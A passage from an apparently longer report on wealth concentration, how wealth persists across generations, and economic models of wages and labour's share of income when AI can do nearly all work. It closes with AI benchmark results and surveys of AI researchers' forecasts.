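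Stakes in private AI companies are probably the most concentrated of all, but no public statistics show how they are distributed among households. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the Federal Reserve assumes every wealth group holds the same mix of shares. Its accounts therefore can't be used to find out who owns AI companies. Some of the largest owners are institutions. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, a non-profit foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Anyone with an ordinary index fund owns a little of Microsoft, and so a very small part of OpenAI. Investors in Anthropic include Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and the Ontario teachers' pension plan.

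Trammell and Patel used Elon Musk's xAI as their example of a company closed to ordinary savers. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, listed on the stock market in 2026, so the public can now buy its shares. The listing made Musk the first trillionaire, according to Stateline. New shareholders benefit from the company's later growth, but the price they paid already included its growth as a private company.

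### Whether the rich earn higher returns

If rich people earned more on each dollar they owned than other people did, their share of wealth would grow even if everyone saved at the same rate. A fortune growing at 7% a year reaches 7.6 times its original size in thirty years, while one growing at 4% reaches 3.2 times.

The best data come from Norway, where tax authorities record what everyone owns. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Andreas Fagereng, Luigi Guiso, Davide Malacrino and Luigi Pistaferri, 2020) followed the whole population for 12 years. The annual return on net worth was about 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of net worth than for people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. The gap is this large partly because people with very little net worth lose much of what their assets earn to interest on their debts. An earlier version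 of the paper put the gap at 3 points for financial wealth alone.

Wealthier Norwegians took more risk and could spread fixed costs, such as financial advice, over larger sums. But people's returns differed even within the same type of asset, and the same people tended to do well year after year. Fagereng and his co-authors attribute part of this to financial knowledge and to skill in running a business. Children of people with high returns tended to have higher returns, but the link was weak.

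Using Swedish data, Laurent Bach, Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini found in *Rich Pickings?* (2020) that the richest households' high expected returns were mainly a reward for bearing market risk. This makes a permanent elite less of a worry, because people who take large risks sometimes lose. A rich family that puts most of its money into one company may end up much richer or drop out of the top group.

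Having more money to invest clearly helps some investors earn higher returns. Piketty reported that between 1980 and 2010 Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned an average of 10.2% a year on their endowments after inflation, compared with 6.2% for American universities with endowments below $100 million. Trammell and Patel expect such gaps to persist because fast-growing private firms will continue to prefer a few large investors. They concede that AI could narrow the gaps by making it cheaper to value these firms and to pool small savings.

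Reports on billionaires are weaker evidence. The Institute for Policy Studies' *America's Wealthiest Are Getting Even Richer* reports that the wealth of the 15 richest Americans grew by 30.3% in 2025, while the S&P 500 index of large companies rose by 16%. But a list of the richest people at the end of a year always over-represents those whose wealth grew quickly that year. Measuring returns fairly requires choosing the people first and then following them. Zheng (2021) did this by tracking each household's wealth from its first appearance on the Forbes 400, an annual list of the richest Americans.

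### Turnover among the richest Americans

*Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (Gomez, 2016) reports that fewer than 10% of the households on the 1983 Forbes 400 were still on the list in 2017. If they left at a constant rate, at least 6.5% of the remaining original households dropped off each year.

The top group's share can grow even while its original members lose wealth. Suppose three people own 10, 6 and 5 units of wealth, so the top two own 16. If the first person's wealth then falls to 4 and the third's rises to 11, the top two own 17. The original top two now own only 10 together.

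Gomez found that the Forbes 400's share of national wealth grew by 1.9% a year between 1983 and 2017 because the wealth of people already on the list grew faster than the country's, and by a further 2.3% a year because newcomers were richer than the people they replaced. *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez, 2023), a later version of this analysis that counts deaths and population growth separately, still attributes about half of the increase to people moving in and out. Rising concentration in this period therefore does not show that the same families were getting further ahead.

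But the contribution of newcomers has fallen, from 3.2% a year in the 1980s to 1.5% in the 2010s. Gomez explains this with a formula:

growth from displacement = ½ × (ζ − 1) × ν²

Here ν measures how much rich people's fortunes diverge in a typical year, and ζ measures how evenly wealth is spread among the rich. A lower ζ means more inequality, and displacement falls to zero when ζ is 1. With Gomez's average values of 27% for ν and 1.5 for ζ, the formula gives about 1.8% a year, fairly close to the measured 2.3%.

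Both terms have declined. The volatility of fortunes, ν, fell from 28% to 23% as the returns of individual companies became more alike, and ζ fell from 1.8 to 1.4. In a distribution of this kind, the average member of the top group is 2.25 times as rich as its poorest member when ζ is 1.8, and 3.5 times when ζ is 1.4. At the lower value, someone who has just entered the group is further behind its richest members and adds less to its total wealth. This is some of the best evidence for an increasingly permanent elite, because it suggests that concentration itself makes the richest people harder to displace.

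Many newcomers to the Forbes 400 did not grow up poor. *How the .0001% Made its Money* (AdvisorAnalyst, 2013) summarises Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh's study of the backgrounds of people on the list. Of those listed in 1982, 60% had grown up wealthy, compared with 32% in 2011. The proportion who had grown up poor stayed at 20%, so people from comfortable but not rich families took most of the places lost by those from wealthy ones. All fourteen newcomers in 2025 were "self-made" by Forbes's definition, according to *Forbes 400 2025* (Particle.news, 2025), and the richest was the AI entrepreneur Edwin Chen.

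Turnover on the Forbes 400 also exaggerates how far families fall. It took $3.8 billion to make the 2025 list, so a family could drop off it and still have $3 billion, or drop off because several heirs had divided a larger fortune. Turnover is strong evidence that particular people do not stay at the very top, but weak evidence that their families stop being rich.

### How much wealth passes from parents to children

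Economists measure how much wealth persists between generations with an elasticity, the percentage by which children's wealth is higher when their parents' wealth is 1% higher. An elasticity of zero means that parents' wealth makes no difference, while an elasticity of one means that children keep all of their parents' relative advantage.

In *The Correlation of Wealth across Generations*, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Erik Hurst (2003) estimated an elasticity of 0.37 between the wealth of American parents and that of their children. If one couple had twice as much wealth as another, their children had about 29% more on average. Most of the parents were still alive, so this figure largely excludes inheritances. Income and the kinds of assets families chose to own accounted for nearly two-thirds of the link, which suggests that much of it was due to earnings and habits.

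Studies of adoptees help separate the effects of upbringing from those of inherited ability. In *Poor Little Rich Kids?*, Sandra Black, Paul Devereux, Petter Lundborg and Kaveh Majlesi (2020) compared the wealth of Swedish adoptees with that of their biological and adoptive parents. Even before any inheritance, the adoptees' wealth was much closer to their adoptive parents', and bequests made the difference considerably larger. In Norway, Fagereng, Magne Mogstad and Marte Rønning (2021) found much the same among adoptees from South Korea, whom agencies had assigned to families more or less at random.

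Inheritance can reduce wealth inequality. Simon Boserup, Wojciech Kopczuk and Claus Thustrup Kreiner (2016) found that bequests in Denmark reduced the top groups' share of wealth, because even a modest bequest is large for someone who owns little. Adrian Nekoei and David Seim (2023) found the same effect in Sweden, but it reversed within a decade because less wealthy heirs spent their inheritances while rich heirs kept theirs.

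Inheritances are growing. Piketty (2011) estimated in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Inheritance* that French people inherited the equivalent of 20–25% of national income each year in the nineteenth century, under 5% in 1950 and about 15% in 2010. In the United States, households headed by someone aged 75 or over now have the highest median wealth of any age group, at $504,000, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. Much of this wealth will pass to heirs within about twenty years, unless its owners spend it on care.

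### Surnames over centuries

A small difference in the elasticity has a large effect over several generations. With an elasticity of 0.37, the descendants of a family with ten times the typical wealth will on average be about 2% richer than other people after five generations. With an elasticity of 0.75, they will be about 70% richer.

Gregory Clark, whose wage figures Allen disputed, argues that the higher number is right. *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012*, by Clark and Neil Cummins (2015), uses probate records for nearly 19,000 people with rare surnames. Few families share such names, so Clark and Cummins could follow a lineage without knowing each person's parents. They estimated an elasticity of 0.70–0.75 throughout the period, despite two world wars and very high death duties. In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), Clark finds similar persistence in countries as different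 as Sweden and China, and suggests that families pass on an underlying social competence, perhaps partly genetic. On this view, ordinary studies miss this competence because one person's income or wealth is a noisy measure of it.

Critics accept that the surname groups converged slowly but question what this means. Florencia Torche and Alejandro Corvalan (2018) showed that surname averages measure persistence between groups, which can be high even when individual families move up and down freely within them. A surname may reflect its bearers' region, religion or ethnic background as well as their family's ability. Kelly Vosters (2018) tested Clark's explanation on American families by combining several measures of parents' status. If Clark were right, the resulting elasticity should have been near 0.75, but it was only slightly higher than the usual estimates. Clark's 0.75 is therefore probably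 too high for a typical family, though it may fairly describe some long-established elites.

*Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run* (Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti, 2021) covers an even longer period, matching surnames in Florence's 1427 tax census with those of the city's taxpayers in 2011. In 2011, people whose surname had ranked at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5% more than those whose surname had ranked at the 10th, and the gap in wealth was over 10%. These advantages are very small after about twenty generations, but the implied earnings elasticity of about 0.04 is still more than ten times what Clark's rate would imply.

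This may be partly because Barone and Mocetti could not study families that died out or left Florence, and successful families may have been more likely to stay. People who have a surname today are also not always descended from those who had it in 1427. Even taken at face value, the results show only a faint advantage, far short of a hereditary elite that owns the city.

### Families that suddenly lost or gained a fortune

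The end of American slavery wiped out the Southern elite's largest asset within a few years. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, compared white families that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people. By 1870, the families that had held larger shares were much poorer than the others. Their sons had almost entirely caught up with the other families' sons by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

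The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the evidence on the sons comes largely from their occupations. Ager and colleagues found little sign that the families recovered by passing on business skills. Marriage and connections with other elite families seem to have mattered more.

China's Communists went further by confiscating landlords' property and later closing schools and universities to many of their descendants. Alberto Alesina and colleagues (2020) found in *Persistence through Revolutions* that the grandchildren of the old elite still earn 16% more than other people and have more schooling. These families do seem to have passed on skills, attitudes to work and ties to relatives.

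Fortunes given out at random had less lasting effects in Georgia, which held a lottery in 1832 for land taken from the Cherokee. *Shocking Behavior* (Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie, 2016) found that winners' sons were no richer, better paid or more literate than the sons of men who had entered and lost. The three cases differ too much for a clean comparison, but they suggest that money without connections or skills can disappear within a generation, and that families with connections or skills can often replace lost money.

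### Moving up from the bottom

Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren, Patrick Kline and Emmanuel Saez (2014) found that 7.5% of American children from the poorest fifth of families by income reached the richest fifth. If parents' income made no difference, 20% would. The chance varied widely with where a child grew up, from 4.4% in Charlotte to 12.9% in San Jose. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2012) found in *Pursuing the American Dream* that 66% of people raised in the bottom fifth by wealth were in the bottom two-fifths as adults.

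People can also share in economic gains without moving up the ranking, by becoming richer than their parents. *The Fading American Dream* (Chetty et al., 2017) estimated that about 90% of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents had at the same age, compared with about 50% of those born in the 1980s. Most of the decline came from growth going disproportionately to high earners rather than from slower growth.

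A lack of capital can itself keep people poor. In *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, Clare Balboni and colleagues (2022) studied a programme in rural Bangladesh that gave a cow or similar assets to the poorest women in randomly chosen villages. Households whose total assets then exceeded a threshold kept accumulating and moved into better work, while those just below it slid back into poverty. This is direct evidence of a poverty trap, and also that a single transfer can release people from it. The households that escaped combined their new capital with their own labour, for instance by keeping livestock instead of doing casual farm work.

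### Why top wealth shares fell in the twentieth century

The richest 1% of people in Britain owned around 70% of the country's wealth before the First World War and less than 20% by about 1980, according to *Top Wealth Shares in the UK over More than a Century* (Facundo Alvaredo, Anthony Atkinson and Salvatore Morelli, 2018). Wealth concentration fell similarly in France. The fall was smaller in the United States, where concentration has since risen more than in Europe.

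Piketty's explanation begins with the wars and the Depression. Bombing destroyed buildings, Europeans lost their foreign investments through revolutions and decolonisation, and governments nationalised firms and capped rents. French prices rose roughly a hundredfold between 1913 and 1950, which made government bonds from before the First World War almost worthless. Heavy taxes on high incomes and inheritances then stopped heirs from rebuilding the fortunes their parents had lost.

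More recently, Piketty has emphasised politics. In *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, Piketty (2025) attributes a movement towards equality since the late eighteenth century to revolts, unions, universal suffrage, public education and progressive taxes. He also suggests that extreme inequality helped cause the world wars, which makes it harder to treat them as accidents that interrupted a natural tendency towards concentrated wealth.

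Jesper Roine and Daniel Waldenström (2009) found that top wealth shares in Sweden fell about as much as in Britain, even though Sweden stayed out of both wars, so a large fall did not require war. Switzerland was also neutral but never taxed the rich as heavily. Fabien Dell, Piketty and Saez (2007) found only a small decline there, which shows that peace and economic growth did not guarantee a large one. The comparison supports the view that taxes made the difference, though two countries are too few to prove it.

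Waldenström's *Richer and More Equal* (2024) instead attributes the fall in the top share mainly to ordinary people becoming wealthy. Over the century, millions of workers bought homes and built up pensions, and Waldenström thinks this reduced concentration more than wartime destruction or taxes did. The top share can fall without the rich losing anything. If the rich still own 70 units while everyone else's wealth grows from 30 to 210, their share falls from 70% to 25%. The two explanations are compatible, because the losses at the top came mainly between 1914 and 1950 and the growth of middle-class wealth came mainly afterwards.

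Gomez adds a third possibility, that fewer new fortunes appeared. No records follow rich individuals through the whole century, so he inferred the volatility of their fortunes from their shareholdings and the variation in company returns. By this estimate, displacement peaked in the Depression, stayed low during the war and the post-war boom, and peaked again in the 1980s and 1990s. Top shares may have stayed low for decades partly because few founders were getting extremely rich.

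All of these accounts are consistent with the old families staying richer than average. According to Clark and Cummins, the descendants of rich Victorians were still well above average in 2012, although the top share had collapsed over the previous century. Families kept much of their place in the distribution even as it became more equal.

### Which channels depend on work

Work has so far helped rich families stay rich and helped others become rich. Full automation would weaken both effects and make inheritance matter more.

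| Channel | Effect so far | If machines did nearly all work |
|---|---|---|
| Education and skills that parents pass on | Keeps families ahead | Matters little for income |
| Saving from wages | Lets people without wealth catch up | Largely disappears |
| Founding companies | Brings newcomers to the top | Disappears if machines also found and run firms |
| Bequests and gifts | Keeps families ahead | Becomes more important |
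| Better returns on large fortunes | Keeps families ahead | Uncertain |
| Marriage and connections | Keeps families ahead | Continues at least in part |
| Spending, bad investments and division among heirs | Breaks up fortunes | Continues unless families prevent it |

The links that Charles and Hurst traced to income, and the recovery of China's old elite, depend largely on some people being able to earn more than others. If no one could, rich parents would lose one of their most reliable ways of helping their children. But wages also paid for most of the homes and pensions in Waldenström's account, and most newcomers to the Forbes 400 got there by building companies. Earning wages and building companies have been the main ways for people without inheritances to acquire wealth.

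Trammell and Patel conclude that a child's wealth would then depend almost entirely on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Fortunes would still break up if heirs spent or divided them. If each generation splits a fortune equally between two children, each heir has a thirty-second of the original after five generations, unless the fortune grows or the heirs marry other heirs. Families can try to prevent overspending with trusts that restrict what heirs may withdraw, and many American states now let such trusts last for centuries or forever. Whether these forces would produce a fixed elite depends on saving, returns and taxes.

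Past evidence on lost fortunes is a poor guide to a fully automated economy, because the families studied could still work. The descendants of a Georgia lottery winner who wasted the prize could earn a living much as their neighbours did. Under full automation, heirs who had spent everything would have no wages to rebuild with, and neither would anyone who might have replaced them at the top.

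## What models predict for wages when machines can do nearly all work

Most economic models of full automation predict that labour's share of income would fall towards zero, but they disagree about wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every kind of work people do, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages would collapse. Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper compares future wages with.

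### The task model

Both models treat production as a set of tasks that people or machines can do. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) used this approach to separate three effects of technology on wages.

The displacement effect lowers wages because machines take over tasks that people were paid to do. The productivity effect raises wages because automation makes goods cheaper and people spend the savings on other things, some of which still require human work. Suppose a firm pays $20 for an hour of some task. A machine that does the same work for $19 displaces the worker but saves only $1, so it creates little demand for other workers. A machine that does it for $2 displaces the same worker but frees $18 for other spending. As long as people still have tasks to move to, a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker is worse for wages than one that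 is much cheaper.

The third effect comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models this effect and finds that new tasks raise wages if they need a lot of labour, but that automation still displaces workers if it spreads faster than the range of tasks grows.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation can limit itself by lowering wages, which makes it less profitable for inventors to replace workers and more profitable to create tasks for them. Labour's share can then settle at a stable level. But if capital is cheap enough compared with labour, replacing workers is always profitable and the economy moves towards automating everything.

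Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks would help workers once AI is general. They break work into very small steps, such as recognising an expression or planning a sentence, and argue that new jobs only recombine steps people could already do. The new occupation of prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it. If machines could do each of those steps, they could do the new job as soon as it existed.

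### When one essential task still needs people

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019), shows that labour's share of income can stay well above zero even as the automated proportion of tasks approaches 100%. This can happen if tasks cannot easily replace one another, because whatever machines make in abundance then becomes cheap and spending moves to the things that remain scarce.

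Korinek and Suh's version of the model makes this easy to calculate. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, and with people doing only the tasks that machines cannot:

output = 1 / [a² / K + (1 − a)² / L]

Here a is the proportion of tasks machines can do, K is capital and L is labour. One unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour in any task it can perform. The table sets L at 1 and compares an economy where machines can do 90% of tasks with one where they can do all of them.

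| Capital | Output, 90% automated | Wage | Labour share | Output, fully automated | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 81 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 82 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 810 | 91 | 83 | 91% | 811 | 1 | 0.1% |

When only people can do a tenth of the tasks, adding capital makes their work extremely valuable. With 810 units of capital, they receive 91% of income. If machines can then do the last tenth too, output rises almost ninefold and the wage falls by 99%. A high labour share at 90% automation is therefore not evidence that the share would stay high at 100%.

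The result also depends on the last tenth being essential. If people could do without it, they would not pay ever more for it as they became richer.

### Wages in Restrepo's model

Restrepo divides work into essential "bottleneck" work and inessential "supplementary" work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work unless the price of that work rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy and food, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. Crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary, and Restrepo suggests that academic economics may be too.

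The results depend on two assumptions. The first is that people eventually learn how to automate every kind of work using a finite amount of computing capacity. The second is that the total capacity available to run AI systems, called compute, keeps growing without limit. For physical work, the model counts the energy to run robots as part of compute.

It follows that compute eventually takes over all bottleneck work. Comparative advantage would not reserve any of it only for people. If only people did some bottleneck task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its value would rise until it was worth using compute there too. People might still do such work alongside machines, but growth would no longer depend on them.

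A worker is then worth the compute that the worker saves. If all work is bottleneck work, and all workers have the same skill, the economy's output is:

output = A × (Q + h × L)

Each worker earns A × h, where A is the output from one unit of compute and h is the compute it takes to replace one worker. Doubling total compute roughly doubles output once compute is plentiful, but leaves this wage unchanged. Workers with several abilities do best by specialising in whatever would take the most compute to replace.

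The limit also applies to supplementary work. If human waiters earned more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, restaurants would replace them. People keep such jobs because the jobs pay less than that. Demand for goods that people value partly for being human-made could preserve many of these jobs, but in the model it cannot make their pay grow with the economy.

In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that no amount of compute can replace an athlete, because spectators value human effort. They also show that this may not matter much for the overall result, because growth can continue without limit as long as machines can do enough of the right tasks, even if some work stays human permanently.

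The cap on wages could be very low or very high, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo uses estimates of the brain's computing power that range from 10^15 to 10^18 computations a second. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If renting one cost $3 an hour, the cap would be about $1.50 an hour at the low end of the range and $1,500 at the high end. Software might also need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same job. In the model, the price of compute eventually stops falling because more compute can always produce more output, but today's rental prices may not be near that floor.

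### How far labour's share could fall

The formula limits labour's share of income to the human part of all computing power:

maximum labour share = h × L / (Q + h × L)

Ten billion people, each doing 10^15 computations a second, would together do 10^25. Restrepo puts the total for the world's computers at 10^21 and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54.

| Total compute, per second | Maximum labour share at 10^15 per person | Maximum at 10^18 per person |
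|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 99.99% | almost 100% |
| 10^23 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10^25 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10^27 | 1% | 91% |
| 10^30 | 0.001% | 1% |

At present the limit has no practical effect. American workers already receive much less than 99% of income (roughly 50% to 60%, depending on the measure), because land, buildings and ordinary machines earn income too. The limit applies only once machines can do everything. Until then, some tasks still need people, who can therefore earn more than the compute that would otherwise replace them.

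Restrepo's figure for today's compute is out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which roughly 16 million were running. Twenty million H100s would perform about 4 × 10^22 operations a second, 40 times Restrepo's figure. A November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests a total of around 10^23 operations a second now.

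If capacity kept growing at that rate, it would reach 10^25 in about five years and 10^27 in about ten. At 10^18 computations per person, the maximum labour share would fall to half in about 12 years and to 1% in about 17. A thousandfold difference in estimates of the human brain's computing power therefore changes the date by only about seven years, as long as growth continues.

It is doubtful that compute can keep growing so quickly. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and thinks the leading developers could keep quadrupling their compute in the longer run only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Thompson and colleagues criticise Restrepo for taking the growth of compute as given. They note that the performance a dollar buys in ordinary processors rose by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. For AI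 chips, Epoch AI estimates the improvement at about 30% a year, but Thompson and colleagues expect these chips to meet the same physical limits.

If labour's share did shrink in this way, the rest of income would go to the owners of compute. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of compute at the end of 2025.

### Why total wages might not fall

Restrepo uses an imagined "no-AGI zone" to prove that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If one in every thousand workers moved to a separate area and produced things exactly as people did before AGI, they could make a thousandth of the old output, because the model assumes constant returns to scale. They would therefore earn their old average wage, say $100 a day.

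Now suppose the same people earned only $80 in the AGI economy. Moving them into the zone would reduce output in that economy by $80 per worker and add $100 in the zone, a gain of $20. But in a competitive economy, firms have already arranged production so that no rearrangement can increase total output. The average wage outside the zone must therefore be at least $100.

The proof covers total wages, so some people could still lose a great deal. A translator whose rare skill once earned $500 a day could end up earning $50 if other workers gained enough to make up the difference.

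It also fails if production needs something scarce that AGI also uses, such as land. Suppose that before AGI a worker produced $100 a day on a plot that rented for $30 a day, which left $70. If demand for land from data centres and power stations raised the rent to $80, the same worker on the same plot would keep only $20. People in the no-AGI zone would have to pay the new rent too.

Restrepo acknowledges this, but argues that AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it did not, wages and land rents combined could not fall, which would reassure people who own land but not those who rent it.

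Thompson and colleagues also question Restrepo's starting point, which is an economy with no compute at all. They think it much less certain that workers would gain if the move to AGI started from today's partly automated economy, and cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo's proof also assumes that workers are paid what they contribute to output, and they add that this could stop being true if the owners of AI became politically powerful enough.

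### Gradual and sudden transitions

How workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, software that could do a job already exists but costs more to run than the worker costs to employ, so firms replace people only as compute becomes plentiful. Total wages rise throughout, but workers in an affected occupation earn less for a time while they move into tasks that are harder to automate, and then their pay recovers.

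If know-how is the constraint, compute is plentiful and each breakthrough replaces people at once. Workers whose tasks nobody has yet automated can earn unusually high pay, because their work limits how much the rest of the economy can produce. When machines take over the last task that a group of workers can do, the group's pay drops immediately to the cost of the compute that replaces them. Total wages can rise or fall along this path. Restrepo expects this path to be much riskier for workers and asks how they might share the risk.

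Thompson and colleagues think the real path would mix the two, since some jobs need enormous amounts of compute to automate and others need better methods. They cite a study of computer vision which estimated that people would remain cheaper than machines for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, which is some sign that compute was scarce. But this shows only that demand grew faster than supply. Automating most of the work that people still do may require better AI, in which case the sudden path would be more relevant.

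### Korinek and Suh's wage collapse

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the amount of compute they require and assume that machines can do everything below a rising threshold. Households decide how much to save, and their savings become new capital. In the starting economy, machines can do 61% of tasks and labour receives 66% of income. The results then depend on how many hard tasks there are and how quickly the threshold rises:

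| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise by about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

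The 20-year and 5-year dates come from a May 2023 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. They are inputs to the model, so the simulations provide no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage falls by 64%, from 1.40 at the start to 0.50 after full automation. A $60,000 salary would fall to about $21,000. Output meanwhile grows by 18% a year, so labour's share shrinks towards zero.

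Wages collapse early because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Once there are more workers than those tasks need, some must compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. With the starting amount of capital, this happens when machines can do 82% of tasks. More capital delays it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a race between automation and capital accumulation in which wages can fall even if full automation never comes.

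Suppose people always have some tasks left, as in the business-as-usual scenario, and machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year. Under Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages keep growing in the long run if that rate is below 18%. Wage growth is fastest when the rate is 9%, and labour's share of income can approach 100% when it is between 9% and 18%. Above 18%, wages collapse and labour's share goes to zero.

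These limits are high because the model's households eventually invest 56% of output, up from about 22% at the start. If they invested 25%, the same equations would give a limit of 2.5% a year instead of 18%. Wages could then collapse even if automation were not much faster than business as usual.

Several extensions change the outlook further:

- **Scarce materials.** If a fixed resource such as minerals receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and lose their advantage over capital after about 25.
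- **Unequal skills.** If workers differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group at the top may earn more and more while most people's wages collapse.
- **Slower automation.** A government that held back automation from year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario could keep wages growing. The economy would eventually forgo nearly all the output it could have produced.
- **Specialised machines.** When AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, the compute for them earns very high returns at first. The excess disappears once firms have built enough of it.

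The last of these implies that, in this model, whoever owns compute at the moment of transition would not keep an exceptional income, contrary to what some fear. The total paid to capital can still grow without limit, because there is so much more capital.

### What separates the two results

The results differ mainly because they use different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with a world without machines, and by that comparison wages do not fall in Korinek and Suh's model either. The wage in their model is 0.50 under full automation, the same as with no automation. Wages today are higher than that because machines do some tasks and make human work more valuable in the others, an advantage that full automation removes.

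Workers in the no-AGI zone may be unable to keep their old wages if they have to rent machines. At the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations, one worker uses 4.6 units of capital to produce 2.14 units of output. Renting the capital costs 0.73, and the worker keeps 1.40. After full automation, each unit of capital can earn 0.50 elsewhere, so renting the same machines would cost 2.30, more than the worker produces with them. Workers who owned their machines could continue as before, but they would earn more by renting them out. Restrepo's proof is sound under its assumptions, but it gives very little assurance about the wages of people who now depend on capital that belongs to someone else.

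The models also differ in what limits automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines take over a task as soon as the technology exists, provided there is enough capital. This resembles Restrepo's sudden transition, and Restrepo also finds that wages can drop in that case. The steady rise in total wages occurs when compute is scarce.

In both models, wages can grow after full automation if AI also advances science. In Restrepo's extended version, more compute produces better technology, which makes both compute and workers more productive. If compute grew by 10% a year and new ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate (a parameter value of 2), output would grow by 15% a year and wages by 5%, but labour's share would still go to zero. Korinek and Suh find that automated research could make wages grow explosively, though they expect scarce resources to stop this eventually.

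In neither model, however, do wages keep up with the economy once machines can do everything and their number keeps growing.

### Rising wages under partial automation

Two papers from 2026 are more optimistic about wages, but neither assumes full automation.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the fact that the average wage equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share. Automation reduces the share but increases output, so for any amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at some particular labour share. They estimate that the actual share is above this level in all 12 rich countries they studied. For the United States, a 1% fall in labour's share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by about 2.4%. They calculate that the falling share contributed about 16% of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019.

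These numbers depend on a questionable choice of unit. The formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars, and the American figure is in the hundreds. If Autor and Kausik had measured capital in thousands of dollars and kept their other estimates, the figure would have been below one, its logarithm would have been negative, and a lower labour share would have appeared to reduce wages. Choosing the unit amounts to assuming how productive capital would be in newly automated tasks, and national totals provide little information about that.

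They also assume that firms compete and that technology caused the decline in labour's share. If market power caused it instead, they expect that the decline lowered wages. The wage gain cannot continue until labour's share reaches zero, because with a fixed amount of capital their formula gives a wage of zero at that point.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models AI as a separate kind of capital that replaces people in some tasks but makes their work more productive overall. Better AI therefore raises wages in the model, and lowers them only if AI can replace labour much more easily than most estimates suggest. Those estimates come from economies in which machines still needed people, so the model is a better guide to the next improvement in AI than to full automation.

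### How near full automation is

*Remote Labor Index* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures how much paid computer work AI can do from start to finish. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

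The best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% in November 2026, and that two other leading models completed about 21% each.

The 41% figure does not apply to all jobs, because the index leaves out physical work and projects that require teamwork or much contact with a client. The index also provides little information about cost, which determines whether firms would use AI for the projects it can complete. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI cannot complete long, varied professional projects.

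Surveys put full automation much further away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The 69-year gap between such similar questions suggests that the researchers had no firm view.

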